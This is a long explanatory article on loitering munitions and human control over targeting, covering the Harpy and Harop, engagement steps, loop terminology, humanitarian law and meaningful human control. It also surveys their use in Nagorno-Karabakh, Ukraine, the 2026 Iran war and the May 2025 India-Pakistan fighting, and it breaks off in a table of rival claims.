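# Loitering munitions and human control over targeting

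## What loitering munitions are and what it means to control one

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can stay over an area for minutes or hours while an operator, or software on board, looks for a target. It counts as a munition because it carries a warhead in its body and destroys itself when it dives on the target and explodes. Journalists often call it a "suicide drone" or "kamikaze drone". Engineers developed the first models in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars, and armies have since used them against tanks, artillery, command posts and soldiers. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired.

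Loitering munitions raise the question of control because they can wait in the air before they strike. A gun crew chooses an aim point before it fires a shell, but the crew of a loitering munition may launch it knowing only what kind of object it wants to destroy and roughly where one might appear. A person or software must then settle the exact target, place and moment during the flight. Governments, armies and campaigners disagree about how much of that work a person must do and how much software may do.

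### The neighbouring weapons

Four other weapons resemble the loitering munition closely enough to cause confusion.

| Weapon | Survives its own attack? | Waits over an area? | Who usually picks the target, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | No | Minutes to hours | An operator or onboard software, often after launch |
| Cruise missile | No | Rarely | Planners, before launch |
| Reusable armed drone | Yes: it releases missiles or bombs and flies home | Many hours | A crew on the ground, during the flight |
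| One-way attack drone | No | Rarely | Planners, who fix the coordinates before launch |
| First-person-view (FPV) drone | Usually not | Minutes | A pilot, who steers by the live picture from the drone's camera |

Bode and Watts distinguish loitering munitions from guided missiles by the much wider window of time and space in which the attack may happen, and by the operators' ability, in many cases, to call it off. Operators can sometimes recover an unused munition. Loitering munitions differ from reusable drones mainly in being expendable and cheaper. Bode and Watts cite about $32 million for some versions of the MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American armed drone. For the Switchblade 300, an American loitering munition that a soldier carries in a backpack, they cite estimates from $6,000 upwards and think $50,000 more likely. At that price, an infantry platoon can have its own air strikes,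 and an army can launch the weapons in large numbers. Larger models with better sensors cost much more, so a low price is common among loitering munitions but is not a defining feature.

Loitering munitions overlap with cruise missiles, one-way attack drones and FPV drones. Some versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile can circle while they wait for instructions. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, the standard example of a one-way attack drone, normally flies to fixed coordinates, but some drones of this kind now carry cameras and recognition software. An FPV drone can wait on the ground beside a road until a vehicle passes, which is effectively loitering. For human control, a weapon's software matters more than its label, so these other types are also relevant wherever software helps to find, choose or hit the target.

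### The Harpy and the Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms maker, built the first two loitering munitions. The two designs still show how widely these weapons vary.

The Harpy came first, and was built to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. These radars move, and their crews can switch them off, so an attacker may know that one is in the area but not where. A weapon that can circle for hours can wait until the radar transmits. IAI first tested the Harpy in 1989, and Bode and Watts list China, India, South Korea and Turkey among the buyers. The munition has an anti-radiation seeker, a sensor that detects radar emissions and steers the munition to their source. Before launch, its users load a target profile, a stored description that a weapon compares with its sensor data to identify targets. The Harpy's profile describes radar signals. IAI advertises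 the weapon as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget" in its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), and adds on its website that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

IAI began developing the Harop in the late 1990s and showed it to the public in 2009. India used it against Pakistan in May 2025. The Harop sends day or infrared video over a radio link to an operator in a control shelter, who picks the target from the picture. When IAI (2017) launched a naval version, it described the Harpy as the autonomous weapon and the Harop as the one with a "man in the loop". According to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), the munition can search a designated area for nine hours, and the operator can abort the attack.

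Sources disagree about whether the Harop has an anti-radar homing system as well as a camera. If it does, it too might attack a radar that no operator has looked at. Airforce Technology, a trade publication, says it has both, but IAI's current brochure lists only the electro-optical and infrared seeker. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) also describes that smaller munition as the only one in the world with both kinds of sensor, which would be false if the Harop had both. The model now on sale therefore probably has only the camera.

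Sales literature needs some caution. IAI's brochure for the Harpy claims over 40 years of field experience, but it appeared 36 years after the first test. A larger problem is that Bode and Watts could not verify from open sources whether and when armies fly the Harpy or the Harop in autonomous or manual mode. The description below therefore covers what the designs allow.

### One engagement, step by step

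An engagement has eight steps: launch, transit, search, detection, identification, selection, approach, and impact or abort. People and software can share nearly every step in different proportions.

Before launch, a commander decides that a certain kind of target in a certain area is worth attacking. Staff enter the area, the route and, if the weapon uses one, the target profile. Humans do both steps in every existing design. The crew then launches the munition, in the Harop's case from a canister on a truck or a ship.

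Software does most of the flying during transit, guiding the munition through a series of map points to the area where it will wait. Even when a weapon has an operator, that person seldom steers it directly. Steve Gitlin of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said in an interview quoted by Bode and Watts that the operator only indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. An FPV pilot, by contrast, usually steers the whole way. The Harop's operator can redirect the munition to another area during flight. The Harpy had no comparable datalink until around the early 2000s, when IAI developed one that lets a person designate targets remotely.

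The search for a target begins when the munition reaches its area. The Harop's operator searches by studying the video, while the Harpy circles and its seeker scans for radar signals.

The next three steps matter most for the argument over control, and they are easy to confuse. Detection means noticing that something stands out from the background. Identification means establishing what it is. Selection is the decision to attack this particular object now, rather than another one or none. A Harop operator takes these steps in turn when she notices a warm shape at the edge of a wood, recognises a missile launcher, looks at what is near it and marks it for attack. Other camera-guided munitions can do part of this work with automatic target recognition, software that compares the image with stored classes of object. Depending on the design, the software may highlight a match for the operator,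 propose it as a target, or start the attack.

The Harpy carries out all three steps through a single comparison. If a signal in the area fits the target profile, the munition attacks its source. The people who launched it have decided to destroy any enemy radar within a given area and period, and the match between signal and profile determines which radar that will be. Bode and Watts stress that a target profile can only approximate the target its user has in mind. A radar signal may reveal the type of transmitter, but not who is standing beside it.

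During the approach, the munition dives. Many designs use terminal guidance in this phase, which is software that steers the munition over the last stretch of flight onto a target already chosen, usually by an operator. The Harop tracks the object that the operator has marked and flies into it. Terminal guidance takes over steering from the operator but does not select the target, a distinction that press reports about "AI drones" often miss. It can still affect control, because if the radio link fails during the dive, the operator can no longer stop the munition.

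The engagement ends in an explosion or an abort, and an abort may or may not reflect a human decision. A Harop operator may break off the dive because a civilian has come into view, and can then attack again with the same munition. The Harpy aborts when it loses the radar signal, without anyone having reconsidered the attack. It then goes back to circling and may attack later.

Bode and Watts identify four points at which the Harop's operator can exercise control: choosing the area, redirecting the munition in flight, inspecting the target before authorising the strike, and calling off the strike. The crew of a Harpy in its original form can only choose the area.

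### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe these arrangements in terms of a loop that runs from sensor to strike. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by itself unless a person stops it in time, so it will attack even if the operator has fallen asleep. With the human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the individual strike after launch.

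As IAI describes it, the Harop has a human in the loop, whereas the Harpy in its radar-homing mode has the human out of the loop. A munition that marked a target, gave its operator ten seconds to object and then dived would fall between the two.

Bode and Watts use the terms differently, adopting a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. On this scale, a person is in the loop if she deliberates over a target or chooses one from a list drawn up by the system. She is on the loop if she only approves a target the system has identified, or has a limited time to veto it. The definitions above put the approver in the loop because they consider only whether the weapon needs her consent, whereas Sharkey's scale considers how much thinking she does. Two accurate reports about the same drone can therefore label it differently.

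One munition may also have several modes. The Mini Harpy combines the Harpy's radar seeker with the Harop's camera. IAI advertises both "automatic search and engagement" and a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage in its brochure, and on its website it offers operation with a man in the loop or, optionally, full autonomy. Janes, the defence publisher, quoted the company as saying that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop the attack at any stage. These statements are compatible if they describe different settings of the same weapon. The terms in, on and out of the loop therefore describe a particular use of a weapon, and an outsider who knows which model an army bought cannot tell from that how much control its operators had on a given day.

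An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a person carrying out those steps, though the draft text under negotiation at the UN words this differently. Analysts often give the Harpy as an example. Bode and Watts observe that most newer loitering munitions are not labelled this way because their makers present them as needing a person's authorisation for each strike.

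### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, predates these weapons and applies to them as it does to any other. Three of its duties govern the choice of target, and they fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks.

The rule of distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects. A crew may attack the radar of an air-defence battery but not the radar that guides airliners into a civil airport, even though both emit radar signals.

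Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the battery's radar stands against the wall of an occupied apartment block, an attacker who expects to kill dozens of residents to destroy that one minor radar must hold off. No formula determines when the expected harm becomes excessive. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British drone policy by the London campaign group Article 36, describes the balance as a moral judgement on which lawyers and states differ.

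Precautions are the practical steps that let attackers meet the other two duties. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. An operator who sees a full bus pull up beside the target during the munition's dive must break off the attack if she still can and the harm would now be excessive.

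A Harop operator can attend to all three duties while looking at the target. Nobody sees a Harpy's target at the moment of selection, so the people who launch it have to make their judgements beforehand, for every radar it might find during its flight. Article 36 noted that users of such weapons defend them as lawful on the grounds that the operator understands how the sensor works and controls where and for how long it operates. This argument has some force in a stretch of sea that contains only warships, but it weakens as the area grows, as the hours pass and as civilians move about.

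### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of that problem. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from his own ministry described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports back to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. According to the note, this would be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. The group Article 36 replied in April 2013 that a promise of human control meant little until the government said what kind. It argued that a person always sets some parameters of a mission, so that alone cannot be enough.

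Article 36's 2013 paper set three minimum requirements for human control. The operator and those who plan the attack must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack through a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

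The group demanded meaningful control over each individual attack, a standard that is hard to apply to loitering munitions. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control ceases to be meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh consideration of target, context and effects. A munition that explodes once can make only one strike, but a commander who releases twenty of them over a province for an afternoon may have ordered one attack or twenty, and the three requirements apply very differently in the two cases.

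The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining it and reports that many states at a UN meeting that May welcomed it as a basis for discussion. It has no agreed legal definition, but accounts of it usually include four components and often add accountability as a fifth.

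The first is an understanding of the weapon. UNIDIR treats knowledge of the system as the foundation of control, and for a munition with a target profile this includes knowing what else might match the profile by accident. The second is knowledge of the context, meaning what is in the target area besides the target. What a commander knows about a district at launch may be reliable for ten minutes and unreliable after several hours. This is why Article 36, in a later paper that Bode and Watts quote, concluded that a larger area and a longer duration reduce predictability and therefore control. The remaining two are time to decide and the power to stop the attack. The 2013 list required a person to start the attack but had no separate item for halting it. UNIDIR suggested that "meaningful" might refer to whether a human has enough time to intervene, exercise judgement, and override or terminate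 an attack.

These components do not correspond neatly to the three loop terms. A Harop operator who has a few seconds, a blurred picture and no idea what lies outside the frame is in the loop but may still lack meaningful control. Whether people can have meaningful control without someone in the loop for each attack is contested. UNIDIR reported that some experts believe people can exercise sufficient control through the weapon's design and by making sure it behaves reliably and predictably. On that view, a Harpy crew that knew its area well and kept the flight short might have sufficient control, but on Article 36's view it would only have set parameters.

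UNIDIR also saw that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without specifying whether they meant control over the weapon system, its critical functions such as selecting and attacking targets, or each individual attack. "Meaningful" is subjective as well. By 2016 campaigners were nevertheless using the phrase to define the weapons they wanted to ban, so the scope of the ban depended on an undefined phrase. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

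According to UNIDIR, the American analyst Paul Scharre saw a problem with defining meaningful control too strictly, because large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the 2014 meeting. UNIDIR also asked why highly automatic defences such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, had caused so little alarm. One answer it considered is that they stay beside the thing they protect and fire at a narrow class of threats, whereas a loitering munition searches for its target. Whether that difference justifies a stricter rule for the munition depends on where it searches, for how long, and what else is there.

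## How loitering munitions have been used in war, from Nagorno-Karabakh to Iran

The number of loitering munitions used in a single war has grown sharply since 2020. That autumn, Azerbaijan needed only a small number of Harops to breach the long-range air defences over Nagorno-Karabakh. In 2026, Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones in under six weeks, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. As far as is known, a person still chose the target of most strikes, either from live video or by setting coordinates before launch. India also used loitering munitions against Pakistan in May 2025, but the longer records come from Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine and Iran.

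### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh was a mainly Armenian enclave inside Azerbaijan that Armenian forces had held since 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and won back large parts of it in 44 days. Azerbaijan had bought many Israeli loitering munitions, including the Harop, the Orbiter and the SkyStriker, according to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020), a study by the think tank CSIS. It also flew the Bayraktar TB2, a reusable Turkish drone that fires small guided munitions.

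The Harops' main targets were S-300 batteries, which could hit aircraft about 75 km away but were not designed to stop small drones. Grasser reconstructed the strikes from open sources in *44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh*. Between 6 and 9 October, Harops knocked out S-300 equipment in and near Stepanakert, the enclave's capital, along with a shorter-range battery, and killed some of the specialist crew. On 15 October several more attacked a site at Kakhnut, 18 km west of Karabakh, but hit only unmanned equipment. Harops also destroyed a battery at Goris. Grasser concludes that every fixed air-defence system covering Karabakh was out of service by 19 October, although he also reports that the Kakhnut battery was still technically able to work after the strike.

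These strikes mattered mostly because they allowed other weapons to be used. Azerbaijan seems to have kept its costly TB2s out of central Karabakh until the Harops had struck. It could then use them against guns and vehicles there, and the fortified towns of Fizuli and Shusha fell on 17 October and 9 November. Grasser found that Harops were almost absent from the front line. Other expendable drones were used there. On the first day, a wave of them scattered Armenian reinforcements travelling in unprotected trucks, and one attacked a T-72 tank.

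Few published loss figures show which weapon caused the losses. President Ilham Aliyev claimed that his forces had destroyed seven S-300 launchers, two guidance stations and a radar. CSIS said he might have exaggerated the numbers or counted damaged systems as destroyed. Six days into the war, Azerbaijan was already claiming 250 armoured vehicles, about as many artillery pieces and 39 air-defence systems, according to Small Wars Journal. CACI Analyst (2021) put Armenia's final losses at more than 190 tanks, a total that includes tanks lost to artillery, anti-tank missiles and TB2s as well as to loitering munitions. Grasser compared both governments' claims with later open-source counts and found Azerbaijan's final figures generally accurate and Armenia's badly inflated.

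Analysts disagreed about how decisive the drones were. European Security & Defence (2021) called this the first modern war "primarily decided by unmanned weapons" and credited the TB2 and the Harop. Kofman (2020) saw an evolution more than a revolution, because airpower has long devastated large ground forces with poor air defences. Most of the details support Kofman's view. Much of Armenia's equipment was obsolete, and its crews did not camouflage their batteries. Twice, about eight days apart, Azerbaijan flew old biplanes by remote control to draw the crews' fire, and both times they gave away their positions. Despite these weaknesses, Azerbaijan took more than six weeks to advance 50 km. The drones still made a clear difference, because an armoured column that attacked on the eastern flank without air support lost five armoured vehicles and two tanks and made no progress.

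Grasser gives no separate toll for loitering munitions but quotes Amnesty International's count of 79 Azerbaijani and 11 Armenian civilians killed in strikes by all weapons. Armenia's rockets and ballistic missiles hit Azerbaijani cities, which probably explains much of the difference. Armenian officials said that a drone hit a civilian bus 20 km inside Armenia on the first day.

A human was usually in the loop, since Harop operators pick their targets from video. Grasser lists the radar-homing Harpy in Azerbaijan's arsenal but attributes no strike to it.

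### Ukraine since 2022

These weapons became mass-produced during the war in Ukraine. Russia uses two main types. The Lancet, made by the company ZALA, carries a camera and attacks artillery and vehicles near the front. The Shahed-136 and its Russian-built version, the Geran-2, fly to targets deep inside Ukraine. Ukrainian gun crews took the Lancet seriously enough to use protective cages and dummy vehicles against it, but this does not show how often it hit its targets.

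Ukraine received Switchblades from the United States, and Britain announced in 2022 that it would send hundreds of loitering munitions. Ukrainian workshops and volunteers put much of their effort into FPV drones, and by October 2023 each side was building thousands of them a month. In November 2023, Ukrainian soldiers claimed that a donated FPV drone had destroyed a Russian Tor air-defence system. A Tor costs about $24 million, as much as some 14,000 such drones. *Clear Warning* (2026), a guest commentary by James Page for the British defence institute RUSI, points to operation Spiderweb, in which Ukrainian drones seriously damaged Russia's strategic bomber fleet.

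The long-range campaign has grown fastest. According to RUSI, Russia sharply increased its use of Shahed types in September 2024 and combined them with missiles. Its aim was mostly "countervalue", meaning damage to a country's economy and society instead of its armed forces. The *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East* gives an average of 140 drone strikes a day on Ukraine before the Iran war. The Washington Institute counts more than 10,000 launches against Ukraine over nearly the same period as the first phase of that war, or roughly 250 a day. Ukraine stopped about 90 per cent of them, but around 1,000 drones still got through in less than six weeks.

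Ukraine has responded with mass production of its own. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) cites Ukrainian officials who say the country built over 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 and that these succeed in more than 60 per cent of combat attempts. In December 2025, the defence ministry reported deliveries of nearly 950 interceptors a day, well above the year's average. These are the Ukrainian government's figures for its own programme. Naval Technology repeats an estimate that interceptor drones now account for almost a third of the Russian aerial threats Ukraine brings down.

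Lancets, Switchblades and FPV drones usually have a human in the loop, while planners normally set a Shahed's target coordinates before launch. Operators may be unable to call off such a Shahed in flight, but its software doesn't choose the target. The number of drones launched in Ukraine is therefore a poor guide to how many weapons there search for their own targets.

### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. RUSI describes the conflict as the first major war between states in which both sides used loitering munitions and drones from the start. It counts the Shahed-136 as a loitering munition, although most of the weapons in its account were used as one-way attack drones.

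The American weapon was the LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System), SpektreWorks' near-copy of the Shahed-136. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026) reported that it was first used in combat in the opening strikes, and that Iran responded with a wave of Shaheds. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the Pentagon had rushed the LUCAS into service in eighteen months. Defense News (2026) listed the targets of the wider American operation as Revolutionary Guard command centres, air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and military airfields. Army Recognition noted that the LUCAS drones were reportedly used mainly against fixed targets like these, and that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, had not disclosed how many it fired, how many reached their targets or what they damaged.

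American officials have praised the weapon without filling that gap. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, spoke of "massive effects", according to The Jerusalem Post, and within a week of the weapon's debut The War Zone reported that he had called the drones indispensable. In April he said "hundreds" of American drones had joined the war. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says 'hundreds' of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026) explains that this figure includes air, sea and ground drones. A spokesman confirmed to the same outlet that LUCAS drones had flown again on the night of 6 April, but would not give numbers, launch sites or types of target. By mid-March the Pentagon was already confident enough in the drone to plan mass production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

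Much more is known about the Iranian side, because the states under attack published daily counts. CSIS compiled these for the Gulf from 1 to 8 March. Defenders recorded 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, and the combined daily total then ranged from 190 to 392. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) alone detected 1,422 drones, two thirds of the total. These figures include drones that defenders shot down, although CSIS calls them all "strikes". The UAE's defence ministry gave a better idea of how many got through in the first days. Of 941 drones detected, 65 fell on UAE territory and damaged ports, airports, hotels and data centres, according to The Nightly's *Iran's Shahed drone*.

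The Washington Institute estimates that defenders had intercepted about 90 per cent of the roughly 4,400 drones by the ceasefire of 7 April. Some that got through did great damage. According to RUSI, a strike on an American operations centre in Kuwait on 1 March, very probably by a Shahed-136, caused the largest single loss of American personnel in the war up to May. Loitering munitions also hit a British airbase in Cyprus and the airport of Nakhchivan in Azerbaijan. On 27 March, a combined attack by at least one missile and several drones destroyed an American E-3 Sentry, a flying radar station worth about $280 million. By then, Iranian missiles and drones had hit at least 12 American and allied ground radars.

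In the crowded sky over Kuwait, air-defence crews mistook three American F-15E fighters for attackers and shot them down, CSIS reports. According to the Washington Institute, the combined drone and missile campaign cut Qatar's exports of liquefied gas by 17 per cent and paralysed commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran was firing fewer than half as many drones as Russia was firing at Ukraine, but some critical targets in the Gulf lie only 100 to 300 km from Iranian launch sites, which helps to explain why the effects were so large.

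American and Israeli bombing reduced the launches but did not stop them. CENTCOM said at the end of March that launch rates had fallen by more than 90 per cent, and by early April Iran and its allied militias were launching 20 to 50 drones a day. On the day of the ceasefire they launched about 137. Estimates of the damage to Iran's arsenal differ widely. CENTCOM claimed to have destroyed or damaged about half the stockpile, launchers and trained crews, while news reports at the time said that US intelligence could confirm the destruction of only a third of Iran's drone capability. A later military estimate put damage to the arsenal and its industry as high as 85 per cent. The Washington Institute suggests that heavier bombing in the last week may account for part of the difference.

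Reports of civilian harm seldom give separate figures for each weapon. A jet-powered Shahed-238 hit a luxury hotel in Dubai, according to RUSI, and the drones that reached Gulf cities caused casualties and economic damage. WOKV's *Rubio says further US military action is not needed* reported that the International Maritime Organization had counted 25 dead seafarers in some 134 incidents at sea by 11 November, but mines and other weapons contributed to that total. CBS News' *Iran accused of deadly drone attack in Kuwait* reported that another lethal attack later that month led to a call in the EU for more pressure on Tehran.

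Fighting has continued on and off since the ceasefire, and the two sides' claims often conflict. In July, *The American Shahed* (Prentis, 2026) reported that American forces had used one-way drones in the air and at sea. In October, Iran said it had shot down a LUCAS over the port of Bandar Abbas, but the United States had not confirmed this when *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) was published. On 15 November, Iran announced that six drones had hit an American radar in Bahrain. Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack, and *Iran warns it will not wait for another US attack* (Hürriyet Daily News) found no confirmation of a hit from Bahraini or American authorities. In early December, Iran stepped up its attacks on shipping and disabled some vessels, according to *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (International Business Times, 2026).

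On both sides, planners usually appear to have chosen a fixed target before launch. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iran's Shahed Drones* (2026) describes the Shahed-136 as flying a pre-programmed course, and the reported targets of the LUCAS suggest similar use. People could still update the plan shortly before a strike. RUSI reports that small quadcopters probably scouted the Kuwaiti operations centre, and that an Iranian-backed militia filmed the American embassy in Baghdad before attacking it. The LUCAS may be able to do more than fly to a preset target. Defense News called it "autonomous", DefenseScoop lists autonomy and swarming among its features, and The Washington Times (2026) treated artificial intelligence's role on the battlefield as an open question.

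### Why armies buy them

The most obvious attraction of loitering munitions is their low price. An attacker can afford to lose nine drones out of ten if the tenth hits something valuable, and the defender may still use up expensive missiles on the other nine.

| Item | Reported price per unit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 | $20,000–50,000 | CFR |
| LUCAS | $10,000–55,000 | DefenseScoop |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–4,000 | CSIS |
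| British Martlet missile | More than £50,000 | Naval Technology |
| Patriot interceptor missile | About $4 million | CSIS |

At these prices, ten Shaheds cost between $200,000 and $500,000. Suppose defenders shoot down nine, the average in the Iran war, and need one Patriot missile for each. They spend $36 million, which is 72 to 180 times the cost of the whole salvo, and one drone still gets through. If they instead use Ukrainian interceptor drones with a success rate of 60 per cent, they need about 15 to shoot down nine Shaheds and spend $30,000 to $60,000, much less than the attacker.

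Defenders use a mixture of weapons. RUSI estimates, mainly from evidence in the UAE, that intercepting a Shahed costs about 28 times as much as the Shahed itself. At the Shahed prices above, that is $0.6 million to $1.4 million per interception, so the defenders must have relied on many weapons cheaper than the Patriot. Cost ratios also leave out the value of what the defender is protecting, so a $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $280 million aircraft. The time needed to build the missiles is a more serious problem than their cost, and RUSI reports that stocks of some key interceptors were running low.

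Armies also value loitering munitions that can wait for a hidden target to appear. Most Shaheds do not wait in the air, but crews can keep them hidden on mobile launchers and fire a few each day for weeks. This tactic put constant strain on Gulf air defences and still threatens ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

Loitering munitions also put no aircrew at risk. In early April, American forces had to rescue an airman who had come down inside Iran, and needed drones overhead to protect the rescuers. By 10 April, the United States had reportedly lost 24 Reaper drones over Iran, which was expensive but left no pilots dead or captured. Loitering munitions are cheap enough that an army can plan to lose every one it launches.

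Given these advantages, more states have begun to build loitering munitions. Bode and Watts cite research by Daniel Gettinger, who counted fewer than 10 producer states in 2017 and almost 24 by mid-2022. Designs now spread between enemies as well as allies. RUSI traces Iran's Shahed-136 back through an Israeli loitering munition to a German decoy drone, and forward to the American LUCAS. Iran also supplied Shaheds to Russia, which then built its own version. CSIS reports that debris found in the UAE in March 2026 carried serial markings from a Russian factory in Izhevsk. If that identification is right, Iran was by then firing Russian-made copies of its own drone.

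## The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days, and for the first time each used drones to attack the other. India used loitering munitions to attack camps it linked to militant groups, and then Pakistan's air-defence radars. Pakistan appears to have sent several waves of drones, although it denied this until the last night. Both states have nuclear weapons, so the conflict is also relevant to whether uncrewed weapons make such states more willing to strike each other.

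Both governments made claims they could not support. *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), which the political scientist Christopher Clary wrote within three weeks of the ceasefire, checks many of these claims against debris, video and satellite images. *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) covers the same events with nine more months of evidence. The two studies give the same order of events but differ over some of the radars.

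### 7 May: strikes on the camps

On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India held Pakistan responsible, and Pakistan denied involvement. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in an operation it called Sindoor. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in the Pakistani province of Punjab. India said all nine were "terrorist infrastructure" and that it had not attacked Pakistan's armed forces.

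Aircraft attacked the two most distant sites, Muridke and Bahawalpur, with missiles and glide bombs. The other seven lay close to Indian-administered Kashmir. The Stimson Center attributes the strikes on these seven to the Indian Army, which reportedly used guided artillery and drone-delivered munitions. *Operation Sindoor and the Evolution of India's Military Strategy Against Pakistan*, from Stanford University's CISAC, also lists loitering munitions among the weapons India used that night.

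Indian newspapers named three models of loitering munition. Greater Kashmir's *Explained* (2025) reported the Nagastra-1, made by the Indian company Solar Industries, and the Polish Warmate. The Times of India's *Bengaluru-made ‘suicide drones’ make debut with Operation Sindoor* added the SkyStriker, which the Israeli company Elbit Systems builds in India with a local partner. A press digest from DRDO (2025), India's defence research agency, quotes unnamed officials on the combat debut of munitions that India developed with Israel and ordered in an emergency purchase in 2021. That description would fit the SkyStriker.

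The Indian government did not name the models it used, as Pradhan (2025) noted a week later in *Silent Wings Over Vermilion Skies*. She considered the Nagastra-1 plausible because most of the sites lay within its 30 km range, but this shows only that it could have reached them. Pakistan said the night's strikes killed 40 civilians, while India claimed over 100 dead "terrorists". The Stimson Center doubts the Indian figure because Pakistan expected an attack and had reportedly been moving people out of likely targets. Neither total separates people killed by loitering munitions from those killed by missiles and shells.

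India lost aircraft that night. Pakistan claimed six, the Stimson Center found supporting evidence for up to four, and Ladwig puts the number at two or more. India had not attacked Pakistan's air defences beforehand, and Ladwig infers that it wanted to signal restraint. After the losses, it began attacking the radars with uncrewed weapons. Zeeshan Shah, an analyst quoted in The New Arab's *The role of Israeli drones in India and Pakistan's showdown* (2025), thought India turned to the Harop to avoid losing more jets and having pilots captured.

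### 8 and 9 May: drones against radars

According to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places in northern and western India on the night of 7 May. India responded the next morning by attacking air-defence radars at several locations in Pakistan, and said it had "neutralised" one at Lahore. The Stimson Center found overwhelming evidence of the Indian attack in video and debris. The wreckage was consistent with the Harop and the Harpy, and with British-made Banshee target drones, which India probably flew as decoys.

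Pakistan's military first said it had stopped 12 drones at nine places from Lahore to the outskirts of Karachi. A thirteenth had partly hit a military target near Lahore, wounding four soldiers and damaging equipment, according to Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan*. Later that day the military raised its count to 25 and then to 29, as Business Recorder's *Irked by defeat, India unleashes drone attack* (2025) reported.

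Both sides appear to have attacked again on the night of 8 May. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 locations along the whole western border, according to a briefing transcript published by the Indian Embassy in Rabat. Officials tentatively identified some of the wreckage as coming from the Songar, a Turkish armed drone, and thought the raids were meant to test India's air defences and gather intelligence. Indian newspapers later described most of the drones as poor-quality models, which may have helped clutter the radar picture. Ladwig suggests Pakistan also wanted to make Indian radars switch on so that it could locate them.

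India described its second round as smaller. It launched armed drones at four air-defence sites and claimed to have destroyed one radar. Pakistan said it shot down 48 drones between that evening and midday on 9 May. Ladwig and the Stimson Center consider the public evidence for this round thinner than for the first.

### 10 May: missiles, drones and a ceasefire

The heaviest fighting came in the early hours of 10 May. India struck at least 11 sites, mostly air bases, and cruise missiles did most of the visible damage. According to the Stimson Center, India reportedly flew Harops and decoy drones alongside the missiles. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* counts this as India's third wave of drones and the first to attack other infrastructure as well as air defences. One drone fell near the Nur Khan air base outside Islamabad and injured a civilian.

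Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and launched the Songar and the Yiha-III, a larger Turkish-designed drone that explodes on its target. The Diplomat lists airfields, ammunition depots and military bases as its targets. Wreckage of the Yiha-III appeared widely on social media after dawn, but the Stimson Center had seen none from the earlier nights. India acknowledged limited damage from drones at Udhampur, Pathankot, Adampur and Bhuj.

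Senior officers from the two armies agreed on a ceasefire by telephone that afternoon, after American diplomats spent hours passing messages between the capitals. The Indian Embassy in Rabat's *Transcript of Special briefing by MOD on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025) records India's announcement that all military activity at sea, in the air and on land would stop.

### The rival claims

Pakistan's information minister put the total number of Indian drones downed at 77 on 9 May, according to The Express Tribune's *Number of Indian drones downed by Pakistan reaches 77* (2025). India's main official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), praises the loitering munitions but does not give the number India launched. The table compares the two accounts with outside analysts' assessments.

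| Question | India's account | Pakistan's account | Outside analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian drones launched | No number in the official summary | Its figures imply about 78 by 9 May | Accept the attack of 8 May; number unsettled |
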